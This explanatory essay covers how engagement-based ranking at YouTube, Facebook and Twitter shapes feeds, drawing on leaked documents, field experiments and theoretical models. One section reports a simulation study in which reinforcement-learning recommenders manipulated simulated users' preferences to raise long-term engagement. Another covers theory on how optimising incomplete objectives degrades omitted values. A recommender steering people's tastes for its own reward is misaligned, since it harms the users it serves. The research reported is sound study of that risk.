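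Google still judges the Shorts feed by watch time. On an earnings call in October 2025, its chief business officer credited recommendations with "robust watch time growth" in Shorts. Google's chief executive said that in the United States, Shorts earned more revenue per hour watched than traditional YouTube videos. YouTube raised the maximum length of a Short from 60 seconds to three minutes in October 2024.

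The layout of the home page can shift watch time from one format to another even if the ranking model scores videos the same way. In December 2025 Mario Joos, who advises large YouTube channels on keeping their viewers, reported that YouTube's desktop home page often showed two long videos and five Shorts, instead of the earlier two rows of six or more long videos. Data from more than 1,000 channels showed a surge in traffic to Shorts from people browsing the home page. Joos suspected that long videos were losing viewers as a result, but his data came from anonymous associates and he had no control group.

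### Did watch time favour extreme videos?

Ranking by watch time penalises a video with a misleading title, but it doesn't protect against a two-hour conspiracy film whose title accurately describes its content. If devoted viewers watch the film to the end and then look for another, it scores very well on YouTube's measure.

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Wojcicki and other executives had been unable or unwilling to act on staff warnings about extreme and misleading videos because they were too focused on viewing time and other engagement. One person who had worked for Wojcicki said she would "never put her fingers on the scale". The Next Web (2019) highlighted an engineer who asked YouTube to stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules, but whose superiors ignored the request.

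YouTube disputed this account. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform". MediaWell's *YouTube Says ‘Extreme’ Videos Don’t Do Well* records this reply and the sceptical response of the technology site Gizmodo, which pointed to extreme videos on YouTube.

Both sides could be right. Average watch time across all viewers may well be low for extreme videos, since most people would turn them off. But a personalised recommender ranks videos by each user's predicted watch time, which is high for the few who would watch such a video for an hour. Gizmodo's examples, however, are weak evidence about the effect of ranking, because a site with billions of videos will contain some popular extreme ones under any ranking.

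The employees' accounts are good evidence of what YouTube's managers prioritized, but much weaker evidence of how often the recommender led people to extreme videos they would not otherwise have watched. Someone who watched one might have subscribed to the channel or followed a link from another site. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare similar people who received different recommendations. The review by Stray and colleagues found that existing studies were too weakly designed to settle how recommenders affect people. The evidence that watch time gave YouTube a reason to tolerate extreme videos is therefore stronger than the evidence that its recommendations turned viewers into extremists.

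### The search for "quality watch time"

By then, YouTube had come to doubt watch time as a measure. Advertisers had begun boycotting the site in March 2017 over the videos alongside their adverts, and critics were calling it addictive and socially corrosive. Bergen and Shaw, citing people familiar with the plans, report that the company had introduced two new internal metrics within two years. One was the total time people spent on YouTube, including reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones.

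In April 2019 YouTube had still not decided how to calculate quality watch time, even though the new metrics already influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators. It would not say whether it had stopped using ordinary watch time. It had a financial reason to hesitate, since it earned most of its revenue from adverts.

YouTube also lacked a reliable way to recognise quality. Reza Zadeh, whose company sells video-analysis software, told Bergen and Shaw that programs of the time were good at "nouns" but poor at "verbs and adjectives". They could find every video about the moon landing but struggled to tell which ones claimed it was faked. YouTube used human reviewers to make such distinctions and was hiring more to train its software.

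YouTube said that it had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. But people who choose to watch an extremist channel tend to approve of it, so it can score well on these measures. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, pointed to Red Ice TV, which critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also use the buttons for reasons that have little to do with the video. In December 2018, huge numbers disliked YouTube's own review of the year to protest against the company's treatment of creators.

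## Likes, comments and shares

A like, comment or share looks like better evidence of satisfaction than a click, because it usually comes after the user has seen the item. A comment also takes time to write, and a share shows the item to friends under the user's name. Misleading headline A should gain little from its 100 clicks under a ranking that counts these reactions, because 80 of those readers feel let down.

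Facebook used this reasoning in April 2014 against links that promised a photo album but led to a page of adverts. Owens and Turitzin (2014), in *Cleaning Up News Feed Spam*, explain that the company detected such links by measuring how often people who visited them went on to like or share the original post. In early tests, clicks on links leading off Facebook rose by 5 percent, which the company took as a sign that people found the remaining posts more relevant and trustworthy. Four months later, it applied the same idea to clickbait by comparing clicks with likes and comments.

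The reasoning works less well for links to articles, because a user can share an article without opening it. The University of Florida's *Sharing Social Media Posts Before Clicking on Their Content May Spread Misinformation* describes a 2024 study that found this to be very common on Facebook. When people share an article unread, the share measures the appeal of the preview, just as a click does. Hoaxes also got plenty of shares and comments, which pushed them up the feed until Facebook began letting users report false stories in January 2015, according to Digiday's *‘Showing people what they want’*.

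Public reactions also come from a small minority of the people who see a post. If that minority is angrier or more partisan than everyone else, ranking posts by these reactions will give the majority a feed shaped by people unlike them.

### Posts that beg

The easiest way to get likes is to ask for them. Owens and Turitzin call it "like-baiting" when a post explicitly asks readers to like, comment or share so that it will reach more people than it otherwise would. People often do as the post asks. But users surveyed by Facebook rated like-baiting posts 15 percent less relevant, on average, than other posts with a similar number of likes, comments and shares. A like that somebody asked for was therefore weaker evidence of value than an unprompted one.

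Facebook responded by showing fewer posts from pages that often begged for likes, comments or shares, while promising to spare those that were "genuinely trying to encourage discussion". The begging continued, and in December 2017 the company announced a broader campaign against what it now called engagement bait, such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" According to *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017), employees had sorted hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model to recognise different kinds of engagement bait. Facebook would show such posts less, and would reduce the reach of everything posted by pages that used the tactic repeatedly. It phased in the heavier penalty over several weeks to give publishers time to change their habits.

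The model had to account for a post's purpose as well as its wording, because people circulating a report of a missing child also ask others to share it. Facebook exempted such appeals, along with fundraising and requests for travel tips. The rule initially covered only posts in English. Facebook extended it to more than 20 other languages in 2018, then to comments that November, and to spoken requests in videos in January 2019.

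### Provocation

Rage bait is content designed to get replies by making readers angry. Angèle Christin, who studies influencers' tactics, described it in an interview with Stanford University (2025) as the "negative, vengeful cousin of clickbait", which often provokes harsh comments. It is harder to police than like-baiting because it contains no request for a classifier to detect, and a sincere political argument can make people just as angry.

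Disagreement is a strong motive for replying. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* describes research on Twitter and Facebook, supplemented by online experiments, which found that people were more likely to interact with political content that challenged their views than with content that matched them. The researchers call this the confrontation effect. A ranking model that treats every comment as a sign of interest will show people more of what they object to.

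Hostility towards the other side also gets strong reactions from people who agree with it. A University of Cambridge team found that, on average, Facebook posts about political opponents got more than twice as many angry-face emojis as posts about the author's own side got hearts. The team saw this as a problem for attempts to make feeds friendlier by giving more weight to "deeper" engagement such as emoji reactions and comments.

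There is also evidence that anger now works better than curiosity as bait. *Emotion Sells*, a 2025 study by Shin, DeFelice and Kim in *Digital Journalism*, separates rage bait from "information bait", which withholds a key fact, as Upworthy's headlines did. Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That’s the Point* gives the study's sample as 568 Facebook headlines from 95 American news outlets. About 18 percent were rage bait and 14 percent information bait. Posts with rage bait were nearly three times as likely to be shared as posts with ordinary headlines, while posts with information bait got fewer likes, shares and comments than ordinary ones. Conservative outlets and those founded online used rage bait more than others, but their use of information bait did not differ significantly.

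The "now" needs qualifying because, according to Corfman's *Clickbait costs you readers. Here's what works instead*, the headlines date from October 2021 and concern vaccination and employment, which were unusually divisive subjects during the pandemic. The study also compares different stories, so a headline may have drawn angry comments because of the events it reported. It offers little evidence on whether curiosity has stopped working, because it counted reactions and not the clicks that curiosity headlines are written to get. In the Upworthy tests, which did count clicks, Robertson and colleagues found no detectable effect of angry words. Together, the two studies suggest that withholding the ending works well when a platform ranks writers by clicks, but that provoking an argument works better when it ranks them by shares and comments.

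### Facebook's turn to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook gave public reactions a much larger role in its feed. The company called its new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and the change is known by that name. In his announcement, quoted by Nieman Lab, Mark Zuckerberg complained that watching video or reading news on Facebook was too often "just a passive experience". The company would instead favour posts from friends, family and groups.

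Facebook's feed already took account of how many people reacted to a post. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the feed, announced that it would also predict which posts users might want to discuss with friends, such as a friend's request for advice or a news article that prompts a lot of discussion, and rank those higher. He warned publishers that their reach, video watch time and traffic from Facebook might fall, most of all if people rarely commented on their posts. He recommended live video, which got six times as many interactions as ordinary video. Goading people into commenting would not count as meaningful interaction, he added, and Facebook would keep demoting engagement bait.

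In his announcement, he therefore told publishers that their reach depended on comments but that they must not ask for them. The obvious way to get comments without asking was to post something provocative.

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. The documents showed that Facebook had given each kind of interaction a number of points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without added text 5, and a substantial comment or a share with text 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on how close the two people were. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) puts this multiplier at 0.3 to 0.5 for people who were not friends, so a substantial comment from a stranger would have been worth 9 to 15 points.

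These values took account of how much people wrote but not of whether they enjoyed it, so a post that upset people could score higher than one they liked. In an invented example where all the interactions are between friends, a photograph of a new baby gets 100 likes and two long comments, which earn it 160 points. A post insulting people who let their dogs off the lead gets 10 likes, 20 angry faces and 15 long comments, mostly from offended dog owners, and earns 10 + 100 + 450 = 560 points.

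Jonah Peretti, by then head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that the new ranking was rewarding divisive material, citing the success of a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying. Facebook's researchers reported that political parties in Europe had complained of having to go negative to be seen. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 percent. Peretti and the parties had an interest in blaming the platform for their own tone, but they complained through private channels, where exposing their own conduct did them little good. Facebook's staff reached a similar view from the data, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

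### Reshares and the angry face

Reshares caused trouble partly because the ranking gave a post credit for the interactions it was likely to collect if the user shared it and other people then reacted. A post could therefore appear high in somebody's feed because of how strangers were likely to respond to the reshared post. Facebook removed this component for posts about health and civic matters in 2020. According to the *Journal*, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the removal to all content if that would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions. In August 2021 the company said it would gradually put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content generally.

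*The Washington Post*, working from the same documents, reported in October 2021 that Facebook began counting every emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, on the theory that people who chose an emoji cared more than people who pressed "like". In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company lowered the weight in stages, and in September 2020 it set anger to zero and raised love and sadness to two likes each. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their overall activity did not change. If that internal result is right, the extra weight on anger had done harm without increasing engagement.

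Facebook denied that its ranking had divided people. A spokesperson told the *Journal* that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Zuckerberg wrote in October 2021 that the company had introduced the change knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook, because research suggested it would be better for their well-being. He argued that a company that put profit first would not have done so.

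His argument is partly persuasive, since viral video did become less prominent and time spent is close to what advertisers pay for. But a company can accept less time spent to get more comments, and the documents show that staff were worried in 2017 about a decline in how much people posted and commented. When he cites long-term trends, he is responding to a claim that few critics were making. Whether Facebook caused polarisation in general is a separate question from whether the points encouraged the Polish party to change its posts.

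### A model of likes and extremes

Germano and colleagues offer a theory of how extra weight on likes and shares might push people apart even though nobody intends it. In their model, a platform ranks news items by popularity:

popularity = clicks + η × highlights

A highlight is a like, a share or any similar endorsement, and the platform chooses η, the number of clicks that one highlight is worth. In a hypothetical example, a sober article has 100 clicks and 5 highlights, while a partisan one has 60 clicks and 20 highlights. The sober article leads by 105 to 80 when η = 1, but the partisan article leads by 160 to 125 when η = 5.

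Each reader in the model has an opinion somewhere on a line. Before clicking, readers can see only which side an item is on, and most prefer their own. They are also more likely to click on items near the top. After clicking, a reader highlights an item only if it is close to his own opinion, and only if he is the type who highlights things at all. The model makes that type more common towards the extremes:

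chance of being an active type = 1 − exp(−z²/2)

In the simplest version of the formula, z is the distance between the reader's opinion and the centre, in standard deviations. The chance is 12 percent at half a standard deviation, 39 percent at one and 86 percent at two. The researchers base this assumption on studies of real behaviour, including one of more than 10 million American Facebook users in which people at the two ends of the spectrum shared a disproportionate amount of the political news.

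Most readers are moderate, but moderates highlight little. The items with the most highlights therefore lie some way out on either side. When η is large these items rise, more people click on them because they are near the top, and the clicks raise them further. In the long run, the share of clicks that goes to an item with position y is proportional to

(1 + η × highlights expected for y) × supply of items at y

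At η = 0, clicks follow the supply of content, which is greatest in the middle. As η grows, they shift toward the content enthusiasts favour. In the paper's simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average gap between what left and right readers clicked on from 1.8 to 2.8, and the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. Engagement also rose, so a platform that maximises engagement will want a high η. The researchers propose a tax on each highlight, which would make a high η less profitable.

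The result reverses if people at the centre are as willing to highlight as people at the extremes. Highlights then concentrate in the middle, where most readers are, and a larger η brings readers closer together and closer to the truth. Germano and colleagues think this is usual for sport, entertainment and travel, because the Facebook study found no excess sharing at the extremes for such "soft" news, so they see no need to tax highlights there.

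Two assumptions limit how much the model explains. First, it places the truth near the centre of opinion, so any item far from the centre is false. The researchers acknowledge that their results may change if the truth lies elsewhere. Second, the model's readers highlight only what they agree with, whereas Facebook gave its highest scores to comments, which people often write to express disagreement.

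### Surveys before and after 2018

The paper also tests this prediction with survey data. For Italy, it uses 26,558 interviews from June 2017 to June 2018 to compare people who relied on the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, before and after Facebook's change. Before the change, 36 percent of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. After it, the share among those who relied on the internet rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to the others. The difference became statistically significant only from the third month, which would fit a slow effect on attitudes. Affective polarisation, which is warmth towards one's own party combined with hostility to others, rose by 0.067 points. That is about 0.12 of a standard deviation according to the paper's table, although its text gives 0.9.

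The American data come from 11,234 responses to six surveys between 2016 and 2019 that asked people which social media they used. In the strictest comparison, the share of Facebook users who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 7.2 percentage points relative to the share among users of other platforms, going from 5 points below it to 2 points above.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, so the researchers had to use internet use as a substitute. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, which could have affected the results, though leaving out January to March made the estimates slightly larger. The American surveys questioned whoever was using Facebook at the time. If moderates were more likely than others to leave the site in 2018, the remaining users would look more extreme even if nobody had changed their mind.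 But unlike an experiment on individuals, the design could pick up the effects of publishers and parties changing what they posted.

### What Twitter users made of their timelines

Immorlica and colleagues reused survey answers from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, in which Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about the posts an engagement ranking had chosen for them. Milli's team registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance. In February 2023 the team recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. Each user installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their personalised timeline while covering the screen to keep the tweets hidden. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They left out adverts.

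Participants then saw all of the roughly twenty tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its leaning and whether it attacked the other side. Because the chronological tweets came from accounts the participants had chosen to follow, the comparison shows what the ranking added to those choices.

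The table gives the main differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers varied among the chronological tweets. A positive number means the measure was higher in the engagement timeline.

| | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | 0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | 0.27 |
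| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | 0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | 0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranking made readers feel more of all four emotions. The researchers had expected it to make them happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its algorithms on whether people came back. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement timeline made people spend more time on the service, but readers in the study only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection.

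This is among the clearest evidence that a recommender's choices can differ from what its users say they want, but the overall result is mild, and the ranking arguably made the timeline as a whole a little better. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The measurements of tone seem sound, since GPT-4 gave similar results when it labelled the tweets in place of the readers.

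Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline built from stated preferences. They scored each tweet shown to a participant 1 if the person wanted to see such tweets, −1 if not, and 0 if indifferent, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement timeline, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the simulated timeline left readers feeling no better about their opponents than Twitter's did. Ranking tweets by stated preferences may therefore make feeds calmer but also show people fewer opposing views.

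The original version chose at random among tweets with the same score. The researchers tried a version that favored those without hostility to the other side, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. A real platform might do better, because it could choose from thousands of posts, including civil ones from political opponents. The simulation had only twenty to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking.

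### Turning the ranking off

Before the American election of 2020, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, began testing whether switching to a chronological feed makes people less polarised, as might be expected if engagement ranking makes feeds angrier. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports on the experiment, which included more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. A randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first for three months.

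These people spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. But on both platforms they saw more political material and more content from untrustworthy sources, so Meta's ranking had been limiting some of the untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, did not change measurably. A parallel experiment removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. They clicked on less partisan news and knew less about current events, but their attitudes did not change measurably either.

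To reconcile these null results with their own findings, Germano and colleagues suggest, as the experimenters did, that three months may be too short and that the experiment, like an ordinary A/B test, could not show how a ranking changes what people and parties post. Both explanations are reasonable but untested, and the null results remain the best experimental evidence on how these rankings affect individuals' attitudes over a few months.

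A later experiment on X adds a third explanation. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on some issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who moved the other way showed no corresponding shift. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in their feeds after they turned it off. The experiments on Meta's platforms could only turn off a ranking that people had been using for years, so they might have missed such an effect. Even on X, however, neither switch significantly changed hostility between the parties.

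### Engagement without ranking

Some of what critics blame on ranking may come from users themselves. Mosleh and colleagues reported in 2025 on posts with news links on seven platforms. Among posts by the same person, links to lower-quality news sites got more engagement than links to better ones. This was true even on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order and has no engagement ranking.

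Because the comparison is within each person's posts, the result can't be due to popular accounts preferring bad sources. It suggests that people respond more to lower-quality news when they see it, however it reached them. Perhaps such sites write more surprising or emotional headlines.

Rankings still contribute, since an algorithm that promotes whatever gets reactions will show such links more often, and the Twitter audit found that a ranking showed people more anger than they would have seen from the accounts they chose to follow. But a platform that abandons engagement ranking will still reward publishers for provocative headlines. On Mastodon, for example, a user who shares one sees the replies and reposts, and can draw the same conclusion that the Polish party drew from Facebook.

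## Why more engagement can leave users worse off

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that maximising engagement could harm users even on a platform that sells no adverts, has no creators gaming its ranking, and is run only to make its users happy. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from watching the guest eat.

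### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes straight to the next one. The considered self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Once a session has begun, the considered self can end it only after an item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

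Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. The paper calls this "moreishness".

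While the considered self wants more, each item brings a net benefit of v − W. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user would then like to leave, but stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of those costs W, because the user gives up something else and gets nothing in return. Adding the two parts gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

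expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self can foresee all this. If expected utility is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five items on average. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its items more compulsive and changes nothing else.

| p | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
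|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | User quits | 0 | 0 |

The average session doubles in length while its value to the user falls to zero. A company that raised p in small steps would see engagement improve in test after test and then lose the user. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

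### Why session data can't settle it

The platform could also have reached ten items per session by improving its content. With p = 0 and q = 0.9, the average session still lasts ten items, but its utility is 10 instead of 0.

A complete record of session lengths would not always help either, because swapping p and q does not change their distribution. If v = 4, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gives the user a utility of 14, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gives 2. Sessions average six items on both feeds, and an A/B test comparing session lengths would show no difference.

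To tell whether people keep watching because they want to or because they are hooked, a platform needs evidence besides engagement. It can count how many people open the app, since compulsive content puts off people with better things to do. It can also insert a pause into the feed, which gives users who are merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who still want more will carry on. Autoplay does the opposite, making people more likely to keep watching on impulse even though the videos are the same. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more compulsive. All these inferences depend on the designer being right about how a pause or autoplay affects people.

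Compulsion and quality can also rise together. If v climbs steadily from 2 towards 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, and the other numbers stay as in the table, utility first rises from 5 to a peak of 6.5, when sessions average 6.2 items. If the platform keeps raising p until engagement peaks, sessions reach 14.5 items and utility falls to zero. A company could find that engagement and survey answers improve together for a while, and wrongly conclude that they always will.

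Engagement can be a misleading measure even when the impulsive self plays no part. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need one short video or a long series. With p = 0, a series with q = 0.9 and v = 1.4 holds the user for ten items and gives a utility of 4, less than the 5 from the five-item sessions. As with the slideshow, the user stays longer only because the answer takes longer to arrive. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can fall short of the best only if it is more compulsive or if it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less per item.

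The same result implies that engagement is a reasonable goal when nothing on a platform is very compulsive and all its items are about equally valuable. Maximising engagement then gives users nearly the best outcome available.

Users in the model know what to expect from the platform, so their expected utility is never below zero. Engagement ranking can leave them worse off than a better feed would, but never worse off than having no platform. That second outcome would be possible only if people misjudged their own future behaviour or developed habits, and the model includes neither.

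### What the objective leaves out

A platform's ranking objective usually covers only some of its aims. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens to the rest. In their example, a recommender's designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and judges the system by the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can total at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

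The starting values in the table are invented. They represent a feed with plenty of diversity and well-being, and none of the four values can fall below zero.

| | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout. The total rises at first, because the original feed gave too little weight to revenue and quality, but then falls below its starting level.

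As long as any diversity remains, the optimiser can trade a little of it for more revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its minimum, whichever attributes the objective includes.

That isn't necessarily disastrous, so their main theorem adds conditions. Increasing one attribute indefinitely must require cutting another, and beyond some point the gain must no longer be worth the loss. This typically happens when each further unit of an attribute is worth less or requires a larger cut elsewhere. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to cause serious harm. Under these conditions, optimising a fixed objective eventually makes the total as bad as the omitted attribute's minimum allows, however carefully the designer chose what to include.

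The theorem's conditions fit some losses better than others. A slot in the feed that goes to a sensational clip can't also go to local news, so diversity competes with revenue for limited space. Community well-being less clearly competes for that space. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the damage comes, and a platform that stopped at the middle row of the table would have done well.

The paper describes two remedies. One is for the optimiser to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. The other is for people to revise the objective regularly. In the model, this works if each new objective covers what people currently care about most, and if the optimiser changes things slowly and without waste. Platforms have also revised their objectives, as YouTube did when it moved from views to watch time. But the person in the model can see the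 state of every attribute before choosing the next objective, while YouTube had no direct measure of what its viewers were losing.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related theoretical failure, in which the objective gives some credit for a step towards the real goal. Even a small credit can make a system that maximises its average reward stay at that step permanently. Time spent on a platform could be such a step if people go there to learn something or arrange to meet friends.

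### A few devoted users

Users may also lose out because engagement counts every choice equally. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who have no inner conflict. At each visit, the platform shows two items and the user picks whichever is worth more to them, or neither. Popular items are worth about the same to everyone. Niche items are worth a lot to a few devotees and less than nothing to everyone else. If one user in a hundred is a devotee, a niche item is worth 99 to that user and −1 to each of the others, so its average value is zero.

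Each choice adds 1 to engagement, whether the item was worth 1 or 99 to the user. Besbes and colleagues prove that if devotees are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always showing two popular items, so it never finds out who the devotees are.

Their alternative begins by showing one popular item and one niche item. After each choice, it updates the probability that the user is a devotee, and switches to two popular items if that probability drops below its starting value. This loses little engagement, because every screen still contains a popular item. The table compares this policy with the engagement-maximising one when a popular item is worth 1. The first column shows how much weight the platform gives each visit relative to the one before.

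| Weight on the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A company that considered only the current visit would lose 10% of its engagement, while one that took a long-term view would lose about 0.1% and raise average utility by 50%.

In the paper's formulas, the average rises only because the devotees gain. Everyone else does slightly worse while the platform learns about them. The figures also describe an extreme case in which devotees are vanishingly rare and correspondingly enthusiastic. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a smoother spread of tastes, using a cruder rule that needed no prior knowledge of those tastes. The rule still raised utility considerably, with little loss to a patient platform, provided that few users liked the niche items.

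### Making people easier to please

These models take users' tastes as fixed, but a recommender that plans ahead might get more engagement by changing them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines systems trained by reinforcement learning, which finds by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over many steps. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. A system rewarded for long-term engagement can therefore benefit from moving users towards the easier ones, even if nobody intended this.

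The researchers tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle. All started near 130 degrees. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The table shows how valuable each recommender's choices were by three standards: the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Training also rewarded the penalised system for doing well by the second and third standards.

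| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system pushed users' tastes towards a single point and got 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted one. Judged by users' original tastes, however, its choices had slightly negative value. The short-sighted system shifted tastes in the same way, but less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift. It also reduced engagement by about 30 percent compared with the unpenalised system, a loss Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

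All of this evidence comes from simulation. The simulated users followed an economic theory in which people adopt tastes that are convenient for them, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting where manipulation would increase long-term engagement. They add that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. Their experiment therefore shows that a long-term engagement objective can reward manipulation, but not how often real recommenders manipulate users.

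The standards are debatable. A recommender that gradually introduced someone to opera would score badly against that person's original tastes, even if they were delighted. The researchers therefore added the comparison with random recommendations, which they treat as a rough guide to how tastes would develop naturally.

To apply the method to real people, a platform would have to predict how they would respond to a recommender it had not yet deployed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes two options, borrowing a model from research on how opinions change or learning one from data. Carroll and colleagues learned theirs from 7,500 simulated histories. Their model ranked the long-term recommenders in the right order but overestimated the manipulative one's total score across the three standards, at 8.91 rather than the true 6.33.

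Real users' behaviour is harder to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment with a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from this and altered their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Someone looking only at behaviour might have concluded that the campaign had changed users' tastes.

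### Paying people to use their phones less

Field experiments can test whether people use these services more than they would choose to in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts in 2020. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

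The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes less a day than the control group, a 39 percent reduction. They still used the apps 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly a habit, which the two-selves model leaves out.

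A separate random draw gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not immediately override a limit they had reached. Limits were optional, but 78 percent set ones that restricted their use and kept using them until the end. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. The average participant would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which people would have little reason to do if they had no trouble stopping on their own.

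Participants were only partly aware of the problem. Those in the control group repeatedly underestimated their app use over the following weeks by about 6 minutes a day, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two effects in an economic model. They estimate that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, a reduction of 31 percent. The tool accounts for only 22 of those minutes. The rest comes from the model, in which using an app today makes people want to use it more tomorrow.

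A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. An average can therefore hide a small group for whom longer sessions are a serious problem.

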